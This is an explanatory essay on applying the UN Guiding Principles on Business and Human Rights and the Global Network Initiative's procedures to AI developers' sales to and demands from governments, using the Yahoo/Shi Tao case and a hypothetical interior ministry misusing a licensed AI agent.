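# Human rights due diligence as a model for how AI developers deal with governments

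## What are these frameworks, and why would an AI developer use them with governments?

Human rights due diligence is how a company continually finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for the harm it may do to people's rights, or may be linked to through others. The standard description is in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Technology companies also have a narrower framework from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics. Since 2008, its members have worked on what a company should do when a government wants its help with censorship or surveillance.

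Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, now have to decide which government uses of their models to refuse. Both frameworks are relevant to that decision, although they are older than today's AI models.

### The UN Guiding Principles

The Principles came out of a failed attempt to impose stricter rules. An expert body under the UN Commission on Human Rights had drafted a set of Norms for transnational corporations, which would have bound companies directly under international law to human rights duties as broad as those states accept when they ratify treaties. Business groups and human rights groups disagreed bitterly over the draft, few governments backed it, and the Commission declined to act. In 2005 the Commission asked for a Special Representative to start again, and John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, was appointed.

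Ruggie spent the first years gathering evidence, according to his final report, *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011). In 2008 he recommended only that the Human Rights Council support a framework he called "Protect, Respect and Remedy", and the Council unanimously welcomed it. He then had to make it practical. By January 2011 he had held 47 international consultations, and ten companies had tried out the due diligence provisions internally. The Council endorsed the resulting Guiding Principles on 16 June 2011.

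The framework has three pillars. The first is the state's duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies, through policy, regulation and the courts. The second is the company's responsibility to respect human rights, which means it should avoid infringing them and address any harm it is involved in, whatever local law requires or permits. The third is victims' access to remedy, in or out of court. Ruggie included it because "even the most concerted efforts cannot prevent all abuse".

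States owe their duty under international law, while a company's responsibility is a standard of expected conduct. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) states that nothing in it creates new obligations in international law. Lawyers call such a text soft law. States have agreed on it, and an investor, an employee or a journalist can judge a company by it, but no court enforces it directly. A victim who wants damages has to find a ground in national law, such as the rules on contributing to a harm.

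The second pillar matters most for a company that deals with governments, though the framework fits this case a little awkwardly. The first pillar treats the state as the protector and the company as the possible abuser. Under Principle 6, states should even use their own purchasing to promote respect for human rights among their suppliers. When the customer is an army or a police force, these roles can be reversed, because the state may do harm with a tool the company sold it.

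Ruggie's framework covers government customers, although he didn't arrange its pillars around them. According to the commentary, a company's business relationships include any "State entity directly linked to its business operations, products or services", and the company's responsibility to respect human rights holds whether or not the state meets its own obligations. A later report to the UN Human Rights Council on technology companies extended this to end use, meaning what customers do with a product, and gave the example of a state that uses a technology for extrajudicial surveillance.

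### Yahoo, Shi Tao and the Global Network Initiative

The GNI goes back to a criminal case in China. In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha, used his Yahoo account to send an organisation in New York his notes on a government directive that forbade coverage of the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. State security officers in Beijing asked Yahoo's China office for information on the account, and Yahoo provided it. On 27 April 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for disclosing state secrets. *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence in Shi Tao* (2005), from the CECC, a US government commission on China, quotes the judgment, which lists customer information from Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary among the evidence. That information linked an internet address, at 11.32 p.m. on 20 April 2004, to the offices of Shi's newspaper.

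Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder, defended the company that September. "We have to comply with local law," he said. He added that the authorities did not tell Yahoo why they wanted such information.

Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, repeated the second half of that defence to Congress under oath in February 2006, and Tom Lantos, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, rebutted it in November 2007. The committee's transcript, *Yahoo! Inc.’s Provision of False Information to Congress* (2008), shows that Lantos read out the order Yahoo had received, which concerned "a case of suspected illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities". He said "state secrets" was the usual label for a phony case against a political activist. Yahoo's lawyers in China had a copy of the order. Lantos also said that Yahoo had no mechanism for its headquarters to review Chinese attempts to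 identify dissidents.

Lantos was acting more or less as a prosecutor, and Callahan maintained that Yahoo had not tried to hide anything. But the missing review is probably the most relevant part of the story for an AI developer. Yahoo had a rule to obey proper legal orders, but it seems to have had no one at headquarters whose job was to ask what an order was for.

The Los Angeles Times reported in *Yahoo taken to task over China* that Yang bowed to Shi's mother at the hearing. Yahoo soon settled lawsuits over Shi and a second prisoner, Wang Xiaoning. Shi left prison in August 2013, after more than eight years, according to a news report in PEN America's *Chinese Democracy Advocate Is Freed After 8 Years in Prison*.

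Under the second pillar, which Ruggie was still developing at the time, Yang's appeal to local law would not have been enough, because a company's responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws". But the same UN text also requires companies to comply with all applicable laws. A company that receives a lawful order to do something harmful therefore faces conflicting requirements and needs a way to handle the conflict.

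The Global Network Initiative (GNI) was an attempt to supply one. Talks among companies, rights groups, investors and academics began in 2006, and the members launched the organisation in October 2008. Ramasastry (2008), in *Can the Global Network Initiative Advance Freedom of Expression and Privacy Rights*, traced it to public criticism of Yahoo for the Chinese cases and of Google for censoring about two per cent of its search results in China. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft were the founding companies. According to the launch announcement, *Diverse Coalition Launches New Effort To Respond to Government Censorship*, they promised among other things to assess human rights risks, ask governments for the legal rationale behind their actions, challenge violations and give whistle-blowers a channel.

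Congress considered a stricter measure, the Global Online Freedom Act, which would have fined companies up to $2 million for identifying users to officials of a country that restricts the internet, except for legitimate law enforcement. Ramasastry thought the bill may have failed because it might have forced American companies out of some countries altogether. The GNI was voluntary and let them stay. Amnesty International took part in the GNI talks but withdrew over what it considered serious weaknesses in the scheme.

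The Global Network Initiative has since grown to 125 members, after 19 organisations and experts joined during 2025, according to its *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Its members are companies, civil society organisations, investors and academics. Companies and non-companies have equal numbers of representatives on the board, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2024), so the companies cannot outvote the other members on their own.

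The principles of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) cover only two rights, freedom of expression and privacy. An annex to its October 2025 *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* states that other rights AI affects, such as freedom from discrimination by a biased model, are outside the principles, although companies should ideally assess them too. The two rights cover most of what a government is likely to want from a search engine or an email service, but not from a general-purpose model. An army's use of a model to help choose targets affects the right to life, and a welfare office's use of one to pick out suspected fraud affects the right to equal treatment. The UN Guiding Principles cover both cases because they apply to all internationally recognised human rights, and in armed conflict companies should also respect the standards of humanitarian law. An AI developer would therefore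 have to take its list of rights from the UN text, but could draw on the GNI's experience of responding to government requests.

### Three kinds of dealing with a government

A government may demand data about a developer's users, as happened with Yahoo, but an AI developer may have more to hand over. Abdalla (2026), summarising a GNI discussion in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that AI companies may hold users' prompts, whole conversations, and inferences about them. An AI agent with access to someone's email or browser may also reach private messages and login details. In a recent American case, investigators sought to identify a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT from particular prompts that the user had shared in an anonymous chat with an undercover officer. A report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site described their request as the first publicly known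 one of its kind. The case concerned child safety, and Abdalla judged the request to be properly limited. But she worried about the same technique being used without safeguards, since a government could as easily search for everyone who had asked a chatbot about a demonstration.

A government may also demand that a developer restrict what its model produces. For example, it could order the developer to make its chatbot decline all questions about a banned political party. Such an order would differ little from those search engines have dealt with for twenty years. Governments can also get much the same result without an order. The Global Network Initiative warned that if governments shift legal liability for AI-generated content onto companies, the companies may remove too much.

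Finally, a state body may buy or license the model for its own use, as the US Defense Department did in an early 2026 agreement with OpenAI. According to *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, OpenAI first accepted "all lawful use" of its models. After a backlash, it announced revised terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

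Purchases of this kind are the main subject here, and the older procedures fit them least well. A demand usually comes in writing, so the company can check its legal basis, ask for a narrower version or go to court, and it often concerns an identifiable person or piece of content. A sale of general-purpose capability gives the company nothing so specific to review. A ministry can use the same model to summarise tenders and to sort intercepted messages, and if the second use is secret, the developer may never learn of it. According to IHRB, OpenAI admitted that it could not control how the government would use its technology.

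A company deciding whether to sell to a government has more freedom than one facing a court order, because it can ordinarily refuse without breaking the law. It can also decide before anyone has been harmed, and it can write conditions into the agreement.

The Global Network Initiative's (GNI) 2025 brief lists procurement as one of five ways governments intervene in AI, alongside hard and soft governance, investment and informal influence. But GNI's principle on freedom of expression still deals with companies "confronted with government demands, laws and regulations", and a purchase order is none of these in the ordinary sense.

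A dispute in 2026 made the matter urgent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused contract language that it thought failed to rule out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

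IHRB praised Anthropic's stand but was uneasy about its basis. Anthropic has often presented its commitments as the values of its leaders, especially its chief executive, Dario Amodei. IHRB replied that "corporate ethics cannot depend solely on the personal convictions of a CEO". Those convictions can change, or the CEO can be replaced. IHRB also put little trust in contracts. A clause that permits "lawful use" leaves open which law applies and who interprets it, and IHRB noted scepticism about whether even the more specific clauses would hold in practice. It advised Anthropic to adopt a human rights policy in line with the UN Guiding Principles and to join the GNI.

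The Global Network Initiative (GNI) makes a related argument for using human rights as the standard. It wrote that much of the guidance on AI risk relies on loosely defined ideas of safety, ethics and responsibility, which give companies no clear or consistent way to identify risks to people's rights. Human rights law at least offers a list of rights that governments have themselves accepted, so a developer that refuses a ministry can cite more than its own preferences. The GNI has an interest in this argument because it works on human rights in the technology sector.

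The alternatives also have advantages. A chief executive can decide in an afternoon, and a contract clause legally binds the parties, which the UN Guiding Principles do not. A company can also follow a due diligence procedure carefully and still make the sale every time. It is therefore an open question whether a procedure built by other industries gives a developer a better basis for refusing a state than its chief executive's judgement or a contract clause. The basis is better if outsiders can check the reasons, a new chief executive would probably reach the same answer, and the answer holds when the customer is angry. Companies that have used these procedures have left a record to judge this by, though much of it comes from companies that governments gave orders to, and less from companies that sold to governments.

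## How do the UN Guiding Principles tell a company to act when a customer may do harm?

Under Principles 13 to 24, a company should adopt a policy and assess the harm it might do or be linked to. It should then act on what it finds, check whether the action worked and tell outsiders what it did. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should also help put that right.

Suppose an interior ministry licenses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, to sort reports to a police tip line. A few months later, the ministry connects the agent to the social media accounts of protest organisers, and officers start using its summaries to decide whom to question. The developer approved the first use but never heard about the second. In a variant, the ministry bought access from a cloud reseller, which sells other companies' models alongside its own computing services,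 and the developer has no contract with the ministry.

### Policy and assessment

Under Principle 16, the developer should publish a human rights policy, approved by its most senior leaders, that sets out what it expects of its staff and business partners. According to the UN commentary, it should also actively communicate the policy to the parties it has contracts with and to others directly linked to its operations, who may include state security forces. The ministry should therefore know the developer's position before signing a contract.

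A human rights policy of this kind is useful later, when something goes wrong. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide from the UN human rights office, explains that the policy gives a company a starting point for putting human rights terms into contracts and auditing partners against them. The guide also warns companies against calling their commitment aspirational, because partners will then treat it as negotiable. According to the commentary on the Guiding Principles, a company's financial incentives should be consistent with its policy. A salesperson whose bonus depends on a ministry signing a contract has little reason to ask about the risks to protesters.

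Due diligence should start as early as possible, since a company can already raise or lower the risk when it drafts the contract. The developer could limit the agent to reports from the public and require the ministry to ask before it connects any new data source. If the ministry buys through a reseller, the developer has to put those terms into its contract with the reseller and require the reseller to pass them on to the ministry.

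Principle 18 covers the assessment, whose purpose, according to the UN commentary, is "to understand the specific impacts on specific people". The company looks at the human rights situation before it starts, identifies who may be affected, lists the relevant rights, and works out how the planned activity and the business relationships involved could harm those people. For the tip line, the people who may be affected include callers and anyone they name. A careful developer would also consider people the ministry already regards as troublemakers, even though the contract doesn't mention them.

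The developer would then need to know how the ministry has treated such people before. BSR (2021), a consultancy on responsible business, lists the customer's human rights record among the questions to ask about a sale to a government, along with whether to make the deal with this customer at all. The developer should also find out which laws govern the police's use of online information, who inside the ministry can connect the agent to other systems, and whether anyone independent checks what officers do with the results. The commentary recommends consulting the people who may be affected. If that is impossible, the company can consult independent experts, such as human rights defenders. Protest organisers and their lawyers probably know more about the ministry's habits than its procurement office will disclose.

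No company can do this for every customer. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, suggests in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that developers set criteria for flagging high-risk sales and investigate those sales further before approving them. Developers can add this step to the checks they already make for export controls and sanctions. A sale to an interior ministry should meet almost any such criteria. In a 2026 report on AI, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) named law enforcement as one of the high-risk areas in which states may need stronger limits, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

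Companies should assess the risks before the sale, then again before major changes, when social tensions rise, and periodically for as long as the relationship lasts. The ministry's new connection is clearly a major change. The OECD notes that two AI systems may each be harmless in isolation and become more dangerous once they interact, and much the same is true of an agent and a new source of data. But the developer can reassess the risks only if it finds out about the connection. Otherwise even a thorough assessment will be out of date or will leave out a more harmful use.

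The reseller makes this harder, because technology vendors that sell through partners often can't fully see who buys their products or how the buyers use them, according to CSR.dk's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*, which describes guidance that BSR wrote with funding from Hewlett Packard Enterprise. But the developer remains responsible. The United Nations guide counts indirect relationships beyond the first tier as business relationships, so the developer has one with the ministry even without a contract. In a letter about the European Union's due diligence directive, OHCHR argued against any loophole for severe harms that occur when others use a company's products, and claimed that a company can always take some reasonable steps. Here, the developer could require the reseller to disclose any sale to a police, intelligence or military body, train the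 reseller's staff to recognise risky uses, and give them a way to report concerns.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

How a developer must respond to a harm depends on how it is involved. Principle 13 and its commentary distinguish three forms of involvement. A company causes a harm when its own activities bring it about. It contributes to a harm when its activities bring it about together with, or through, someone else. It is directly linked to a harm when it has neither caused nor contributed to it, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services.

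| Involvement | How it could arise with the ministry | What the developer should do | Does it owe a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | A flaw in the agent exposes callers' names to other customers | Stop or prevent the harm | Yes |
| Contributing | The developer's engineers adapt the agent to rank protest organisers | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce any harm that remains | Yes, for its contribution |
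| Directly linked | The ministry makes the connection itself, against the contract and without the developer's knowledge | Use its leverage to get the ministry to stop, and build more if it has too little | No, though it may choose to help |

Most cases about government customers will depend on whether the company contributed to the harm or was only linked to it. The United Nations guide gives the example of a company accused of contributing because it gave data about internet users to a government, which used the data to trace and prosecute dissidents. Yahoo did essentially this in the Shi Tao case. The guide's example of mere linkage involves a company whose scanners are used by medical institutions to identify female foetuses, which makes it easier for parents to abort them in favour of boys. The scanner has many good uses, and someone other than its maker chose this harmful one.

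AI developers will naturally compare themselves to the scanner's maker. The comparison works for the ministry's first weeks of unauthorised use, but a seller's actions can weaken it in several ways.

One way a company can contribute to a harm is by shaping its product for the harmful purpose. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, says a company may be contributing to a harm even where a third party uses its product to do it. OHCHR's *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022) counts design, development, marketing, sale or licensing, and deployment among a technology company's own activities. If the developer's engineers build the connection to social media, or tune the agent to recognise the most influential organisers, the developer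 is supplying a tool adapted to the ministry's purpose rather than a general-purpose tool that the ministry misused. A sales presentation that recommends the agent for "protest monitoring" would also count against the developer, even if nobody changed the code.

A company's choice of customer also affects whether it contributes to harm. The OECD describes a hypothetical Company X, which sells a worker-monitoring system that can flag frequent negative statements about an employer. One buyer, with a reported fine for unlawful union busting, uses the system to help identify and dismiss employees it believes are organising a union. According to the guidance, Company X contributes to this harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made harm more likely. In a second version, a university obtains the system for a study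 of productivity and then secretly monitors its own staff. Company X does not contribute in this case, because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect harm.

The tip line falls between these two versions because sorting tips is a legitimate purpose, like the university's study, but the ministry may have a record like the union-busting employer's. The OECD doesn't say how many of the three features are enough. If the ministry had jailed organisers the year before, and the developer sold it an agent that any officer could connect to any website, the developer would struggle to argue that it hadn't expected the later use.

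A company can also come to contribute to harm by doing nothing. The commentary to Principle 13 counts omissions among a company's activities, and the OECD warns that a direct link may become a contribution over time if the company continues the relationship and does nothing to reduce the risk. If a rights group sends the developer evidence of the monitoring in March, and the developer renews the licence in June without asking the ministry anything, the developer is probably contributing by then. An AI company that runs the model on its own servers is in a weaker position here than the maker of a scanner, because it keeps providing the service with every query.

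None of these texts specifies how much a company must know, or how long it may wait, before linkage becomes contribution. The developer has an interest in calling its involvement linkage, because it then does not have to provide a remedy. For complicated cases of linkage, the United Nations commentary advises companies to get independent expert advice on how to respond. It would make sense to ask the same experts, rather than the team that sold the licence, which form of involvement applies.

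Selling through the reseller makes it more likely that the developer is only linked to the harm, rather than contributing to it, because the reseller chose the customer and set up the service. But the same test applies, and the developer couldn't rely on having no contract with the ministry if it had lent the reseller two engineers to get the ministry's connection working.

### Why severity outranks likelihood

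A developer that reviews the ministry will find more problems than it can deal with at once. Under Principle 24, it should begin with the most severe, or with those that would become impossible to put right if it waited. The commentary to Principle 14 defines severity by the harm's scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its "irremediable character". The last is about how far anyone can restore the victims to a situation equivalent to the one they were in before. According to the United Nations guide, money counts only as far as it can bring about that restoration, and a harm can be severe on one criterion alone.

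Ordinary risk assessment considers both the severity and the probability of an event. In human rights due diligence, the guide calls severity "the predominant factor", though probability may help to decide the order of work in some circumstances. Suppose the agent misfiles one noise complaint in fifty. This happens every day, but it does little damage and a clerk can correct it. Much more rarely, the agent matches an anonymous account to the wrong woman, and the police hold her for three months. A calculation based on cost to the company could easily rank the misfiled complaints higher, because they annoy the customer. The developer should still deal with the false match first, because the woman's detention cannot be undone.

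Monitoring organisers would be a severe harm even if the agent made no mistakes. The OECD's examples of harms of significant scale include using AI to monitor a target group's movements and daily habits in order to facilitate actions against it. The scope of the harm also extends beyond the organisers, since their followers may stop attending protests once they learn that the police are monitoring the organisers.

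Likelihood has a larger role in the OECD's guidance, where the significance of a harm depends on both its severity and its likelihood. This seems more practical for a general-purpose model. Almost any customer could conceivably put such a model to terrible use, so severity alone would flag nearly every sale. Likelihood, judged mostly from customers' track records, helps the developer choose which of them to investigate. Once the developer has identified a possible grave harm at a particular ministry, low probability is a poor reason to delay dealing with it.

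The reseller makes no difference to any of this. The harm to the organisers is equally severe whoever sent the ministry its invoice.

### Turning severity into measurements

A developer can test part of this before it sells anything. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) turns the UN criteria into a three-stage method for evaluating models. Evaluators first choose a concrete setting and identify the tasks in which the model's output could affect people's rights. They then define undesirable behaviour in those tasks and design measures for it. Finally, they interpret the results separately for each right.

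The measures correspond fairly directly to the criteria. The rate of undesirable outputs represents likelihood, and a severity score, for example from 0 to 1, represents scale. For scope, evaluators can use fairness measures, which show whether the model performs worse for some groups than for others. In the final stage, they also consider how often people will use the model for the task, because a rare error in a very common task may still be a substantial risk.

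Suppose the tip-line agent handles 200,000 reports a year and wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of them as evidence of planned violence, producing 1,000 false alarms. An evaluator might score the harm of a false alarm at 0.2 if an officer only rereads the report, and at 0.9 if the police arrest someone because of it. Testing can establish the error rate, but the harm score depends on what the ministry does with the flagged reports.

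Raman and colleagues tried the method on political journalism by comparing five publicly available models. The models had to write about Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Undesirable behaviours included repeating the claim without signalling that it was false, omitting it or playing it down, and denying it without evidence or context. This setting suits the method well because a newspaper and the evaluators want roughly the same thing from the model, and editors can correct its mistakes.

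The ministry may want exactly what the evaluators fear. An agent that identifies every organiser correctly would score perfectly for accuracy and be more dangerous than one that makes mistakes. Evaluators could instead treat any identification of an organiser as undesirable and count how often the agent complies. The developer would then learn whether its safeguards work, which is worth knowing, but not whether the ministry intends to monitor organisers, whether a judge supervises the police, or what happens to someone after a match.

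The framework deliberately excludes remediability from its measures. Raman and colleagues explain that it depends on what the person or organisation using the model can do to correct a harm, and they return to it as a matter of judgement in the final stage. Because evaluators start from a concrete use, a test of tip sorting covers only tip sorting. To test for the social media connection, the developer would have to think of it in advance or learn of it in time to test again. The method checks the product well but can replace very little of the inquiry into the customer.

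### Leverage, and when to leave

Once the developer knows about the monitoring, it has to act. Principle 19 first requires it to make someone at the right level responsible, with a budget and a decision-making process that allow an effective response. The developer doesn't meet this standard if it gives the job to an adviser who can write a memo about the ministry but can't suspend its account.

If the developer is contributing to the harm, it should end its contribution, even if the ministry objects. It might disable the connection, withdraw the engineers who maintain it, or restrict the agent's access to social media. It should then use its leverage to reduce the harm that remains. The United Nations commentary defines leverage as the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. The ability to switch something off is different, because a ministry that loses the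 connection can buy another model or have its officers read the accounts themselves, and the organisers might be hardly any safer even though the developer is no longer taking part.

Under Principle 19 and its commentary, if the developer is only linked to the harm, it should first use whatever leverage it has to prevent or reduce it. If it has too little, it should look for ways to get more, such as offering the ministry training or other incentives, or working with others. If it still can't prevent or reduce the harm, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account credible assessments of the harm that leaving would do.

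The developer might begin by demanding an explanation from the ministry and pointing to the contract. It could offer to help set up an audit trail that an independent inspector can read. The ministry's other suppliers might agree to raise the same objection. The developer probably had the most leverage before the contract was signed, when the ministry didn't yet have the model, and it gains leverage again when the licence comes up for renewal. It has the least if the ministry runs a copy of the model on its own machines, because the developer then can't restrict access.

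Withdrawing could also do harm. If the agent picks out calls about missing children from thousands of complaints about parking, for example, an abrupt shutdown would delay the police for weeks. That would be a good reason to keep the tip line running during a transition, or to end only the social media use if the developer can reliably separate the two, but a poor one for changing nothing. The developer should also be sceptical of its own claim that a less scrupulous competitor would take over. The claim may be true, but any supplier could make it, and the commentary requires a credible assessment.

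Deciding whether to leave is harder when the relationship is "crucial" to the company. Under the commentary, a relationship could be crucial if it provides a product or service that is essential to the company's business and has no reasonable alternative source. A factory's relationship with its only supplier of a metal fits this definition. Even a very large government contract would be hard to fit into it, because a ministry mainly provides money, which a developer can normally get elsewhere. Even where a relationship is crucial, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change before it decides whether to leave. If it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show its ongoing efforts to reduce the harm, and it has to accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

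The word "consider" weakens this rule because Principle 19 sets no deadline, so a company could go on considering for years while still collecting licence fees. The OECD is firmer. When severe harm is occurring, it advises companies to stop deploying the system, in a responsible way, until they can manage the risk sufficiently. A company that is causing or contributing to harm through activities that are hard to stop, such as government services or long contracts, should draw up a roadmap for stopping them. A developer could combine the two texts by giving the ministry a deadline, which should be only days away if officers are already detaining organisers.

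When a developer sells through a reseller, its leverage over the ministry depends on a company that may be much larger than itself. It can ask the reseller to suspend the ministry's access. If the reseller refuses, the developer may have to choose between tolerating the monitoring and withdrawing its models from the reseller, which would also cut off hospitals and schools that have done nothing wrong. A clause that lets the developer have a single customer suspended would avoid this, but it has to be in the contract from the start.

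### Tracking, reporting and remedy

If the developer disables the connection, under Principle 20 it should then check whether this worked, using both numbers and qualitative evidence and consulting people outside the company, including those affected. Numbers alone could easily mislead it, because the count of connected accounts would fall to zero even if officers had begun copying organisers' posts into the tip line by hand, as if the public had reported them. A defence lawyer who sees the agent's phrasing in a police file might notice this before the developer's engineers do. If a reseller holds the usage records, the developer needs a right to see them, or at least to have someone it trusts inspect them.

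Under Principle 21, a company should report formally on how it deals with any risk of severe harm, and give enough information for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate. According to the United Nations commentary, independent verification can make such reports more credible. An AI developer would have to say something about what it found, what it asked for and what changed. A sentence in its annual report about its "commitment to responsible public sector use" would not be enough. The report must not endanger the people affected or the company's staff, or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality, so the developer might describe the misuse without revealing which organiser complained. A government's preference for secrecy is not one of these exceptions, although a law that imposes secrecy would create a different kind of conflict.

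Whether a company is responsible for providing a remedy depends on how it was involved in the harm. Under Principle 22, a company that has caused or contributed to a harm should provide for a remedy or cooperate in one. According to the United Nations guide, this may mean an apology, compensation, restoring what the person lost, or a guarantee that the harm won't recur. The developer can't release the woman whom the police detained after a false match, but it can preserve the records that show how the agent made the match, supply them through a proper legal process, correct the fault and compensate her for its share of the harm. If the developer was only linked to the harm, it has no responsibility to provide any of this, but it still has to press the ministry to prevent the harm from happening again.

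The woman in the cell first needs a way to reach the developer. Principle 29 calls on companies to set up or join a complaints process for people they may harm, and under its commentary, people can raise complaints that do not amount to alleged human rights abuses. Such a process is fairly simple for consumer products, but the woman may never learn that an AI agent was involved. If the ministry bought it through a reseller, even her lawyer may not know which developer to write to. This part of the process perhaps works least well for sales to governments, because the victims are not the company's users and the customer has reasons to keep them uninformed.

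### When the law and human rights conflict

Even if the ministry's monitoring is legal, as it will probably claim, that does not settle the matter, just as it did not for Yahoo in China. A national law may itself fail the three-part test, which requires a clear legal basis, a legitimate aim, and both necessity and proportionality. Even strict AI laws leave gaps. The EU's AI Act bans certain systems but allows companies to export them outside the Union, according to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025).

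Principle 23 says companies should look for ways to honour human rights principles when a legal requirement conflicts with them. The UN commentary says a company that can't fully meet its responsibility should respect those principles as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate its efforts.

Real conflicts between national law and human rights are rarer for a seller than they seem, because a law that permits the ministry to monitor organisers doesn't oblige anyone to sell it the means to do so. A conflict arises when the state compels the developer itself, for instance by ordering it to restore the connection or forbidding it to tell anyone about the monitoring. The developer then has to work out what the order leaves it free to do. It might challenge the order in court, comply only as far as the order strictly requires, or stop offering the service in that country if the law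 lets it. If the order went to the reseller, perhaps under another country's law, the developer may have no standing to contest it and may not even know about it.

Under Principle 23, companies should also treat the risk of causing or contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate, that is, as a risk that could put the company or its managers in court. International law has no uniform definition of such abuses, but the United Nations guide generally includes torture, enforced disappearances, and arbitrary and prolonged detention. If the ministry holds organisers for months without trial, this part of Principle 23 applies to the developer.

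Under the prevailing standard in international criminal law, a person aids and abets a crime by knowingly giving practical help that has a substantial effect on it. Due diligence can therefore help or hurt a company in court. According to the United Nations commentary, due diligence should help a company show that it took every reasonable step to avoid involvement, but it doesn't automatically absolve the company of liability. A developer that investigates the ministry, learns about the detentions and keeps providing the service has created evidence that it knew. A company that doesn't investigate, which some lawyers might consider safer, has already failed in its responsibility under the Guiding Principles, and a court may not believe that it didn't know after a rights group had publicly warned it.

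## How do GNI companies handle a government demand, and who checks them?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should honour human rights as far as it can when national law conflicts with them. The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* turn this into a procedure for when a government orders a company to hand over users' data or block content. Every two or three years, an outside assessor reviews how well each member company follows the guidelines. The procedure is sensible and fairly detailed, but the checks on it are weaker, especially when a government acts in secret or threatens a company's staff.

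### The steps for a demand

Suppose the police order an AI company to identify everyone who asked its chatbot about last Saturday's demonstration. Under the guidelines, the company should already have a written policy for such orders. A sufficiently senior manager should oversee and approve the procedures, and the company should keep a record of every demand.

The company first insists that the police follow their own country's legal process. It asks for the order in writing, with its legal basis, the name of the agency, and the name, title and signature of the official who authorised it. An officer who has to sign a request for a list of protesters may think again, and a court can later establish who asked. Some laws permit spoken demands, and an emergency may leave no time for a written one. In those cases, the company should make its own record of what the official wanted.

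Next, the company interprets the order narrowly. If the wording allows, it might hand over account names but not conversations. It also interprets the agency's jurisdiction narrowly, for instance by supplying data only on users inside the country. Exiles who asked the chatbot the same question from abroad would then stay off the list.

If the order still looks too broad, or inconsistent with local law or human rights standards, the company can ask the officials to clarify or change it, seek help from other authorities, international human rights bodies or NGOs, or challenge it in the country's courts. An order covering everyone who was curious about a demonstration should prompt one of these responses, since it would be hard to justify as necessary or proportionate.

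But the company has to do these things only "in appropriate cases and circumstances". The guidelines say it is neither practical nor desirable to challenge every bad order, and let companies choose cases based on severity, cost, the chance of winning and whether the order is part of a larger trend, among other criteria. This is reasonable for a company that receives thousands of orders a year, but it also means a company can comply with a bad order and still follow the guidelines.

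Finally, the company should be open with its users. It should publish the laws that can require it to hand over data and its procedures for responding. When it blocks content for a government, it should promptly tell users why and on whose authority. The guidelines don't expressly require it to notify a person whose data it has handed over, even though that person may urgently need a lawyer. But assessors ask companies how and when they tell users about disclosures to government agencies, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024). A company can give such notice only where the law allows it.

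Some companies have built the framework into their own rules. Google's *Privacy & Terms* allows the company to give user data to a government outside the United States only if doing so is consistent with American law, the requesting country's law, Google's own policies and the GNI's principles. Google could therefore refuse a police request even if it complies with the requesting country's law.

Most of these steps would probably not have saved Shi Tao, the journalist whom Yahoo helped to identify. The Chinese order was already in writing and named a suspected offence. Reading it narrowly would hardly have helped, because the police wanted information about only one account. A challenge in a Chinese court would probably have failed. To protect him, the order would have had to reach someone senior who was willing to check it against human rights standards and refuse it if it didn't meet them.

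Yahoo could also have reduced the risk before any order arrived. Under the guidelines, companies should assess the dangers of collecting and storing personal information in each country where they operate. An AI company might protect more people by deleting conversations after a month than by having a good legal department, because the police can't obtain deleted conversations.

GNI members also promise not to enter voluntary agreements that require them to limit users' expression or privacy in ways inconsistent with the principles. A contract with a government ministry is a voluntary agreement, but the promise concerns users. If the ministry used a developer's model to watch a protester who had never used the model, the promise would not obviously protect that protester.

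### How the assessment works

A new member assesses itself after its first year, and independent assessments follow every two to three years. The company chooses an assessor from a pool the GNI accredits, pays the fee, and negotiates the timetable and geographical scope in a separate contract.

This creates a conflict of interest, which the GNI tries to limit. According to its *Assessment FAQ*, assessors must follow a policy on gifts and disclose anything that might affect their independence. For twelve months afterwards, they may not take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so the arrangement is not unusual, but an assessor who hopes to be hired again in three years still has some reason to be lenient.

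The assessment includes a review of the company's policies and procedures. The assessor asks, for example, when staff must take a problem to more senior people and what the company does if a government won't put an order in writing. The suggested answers are short, often 50 or 100 words.

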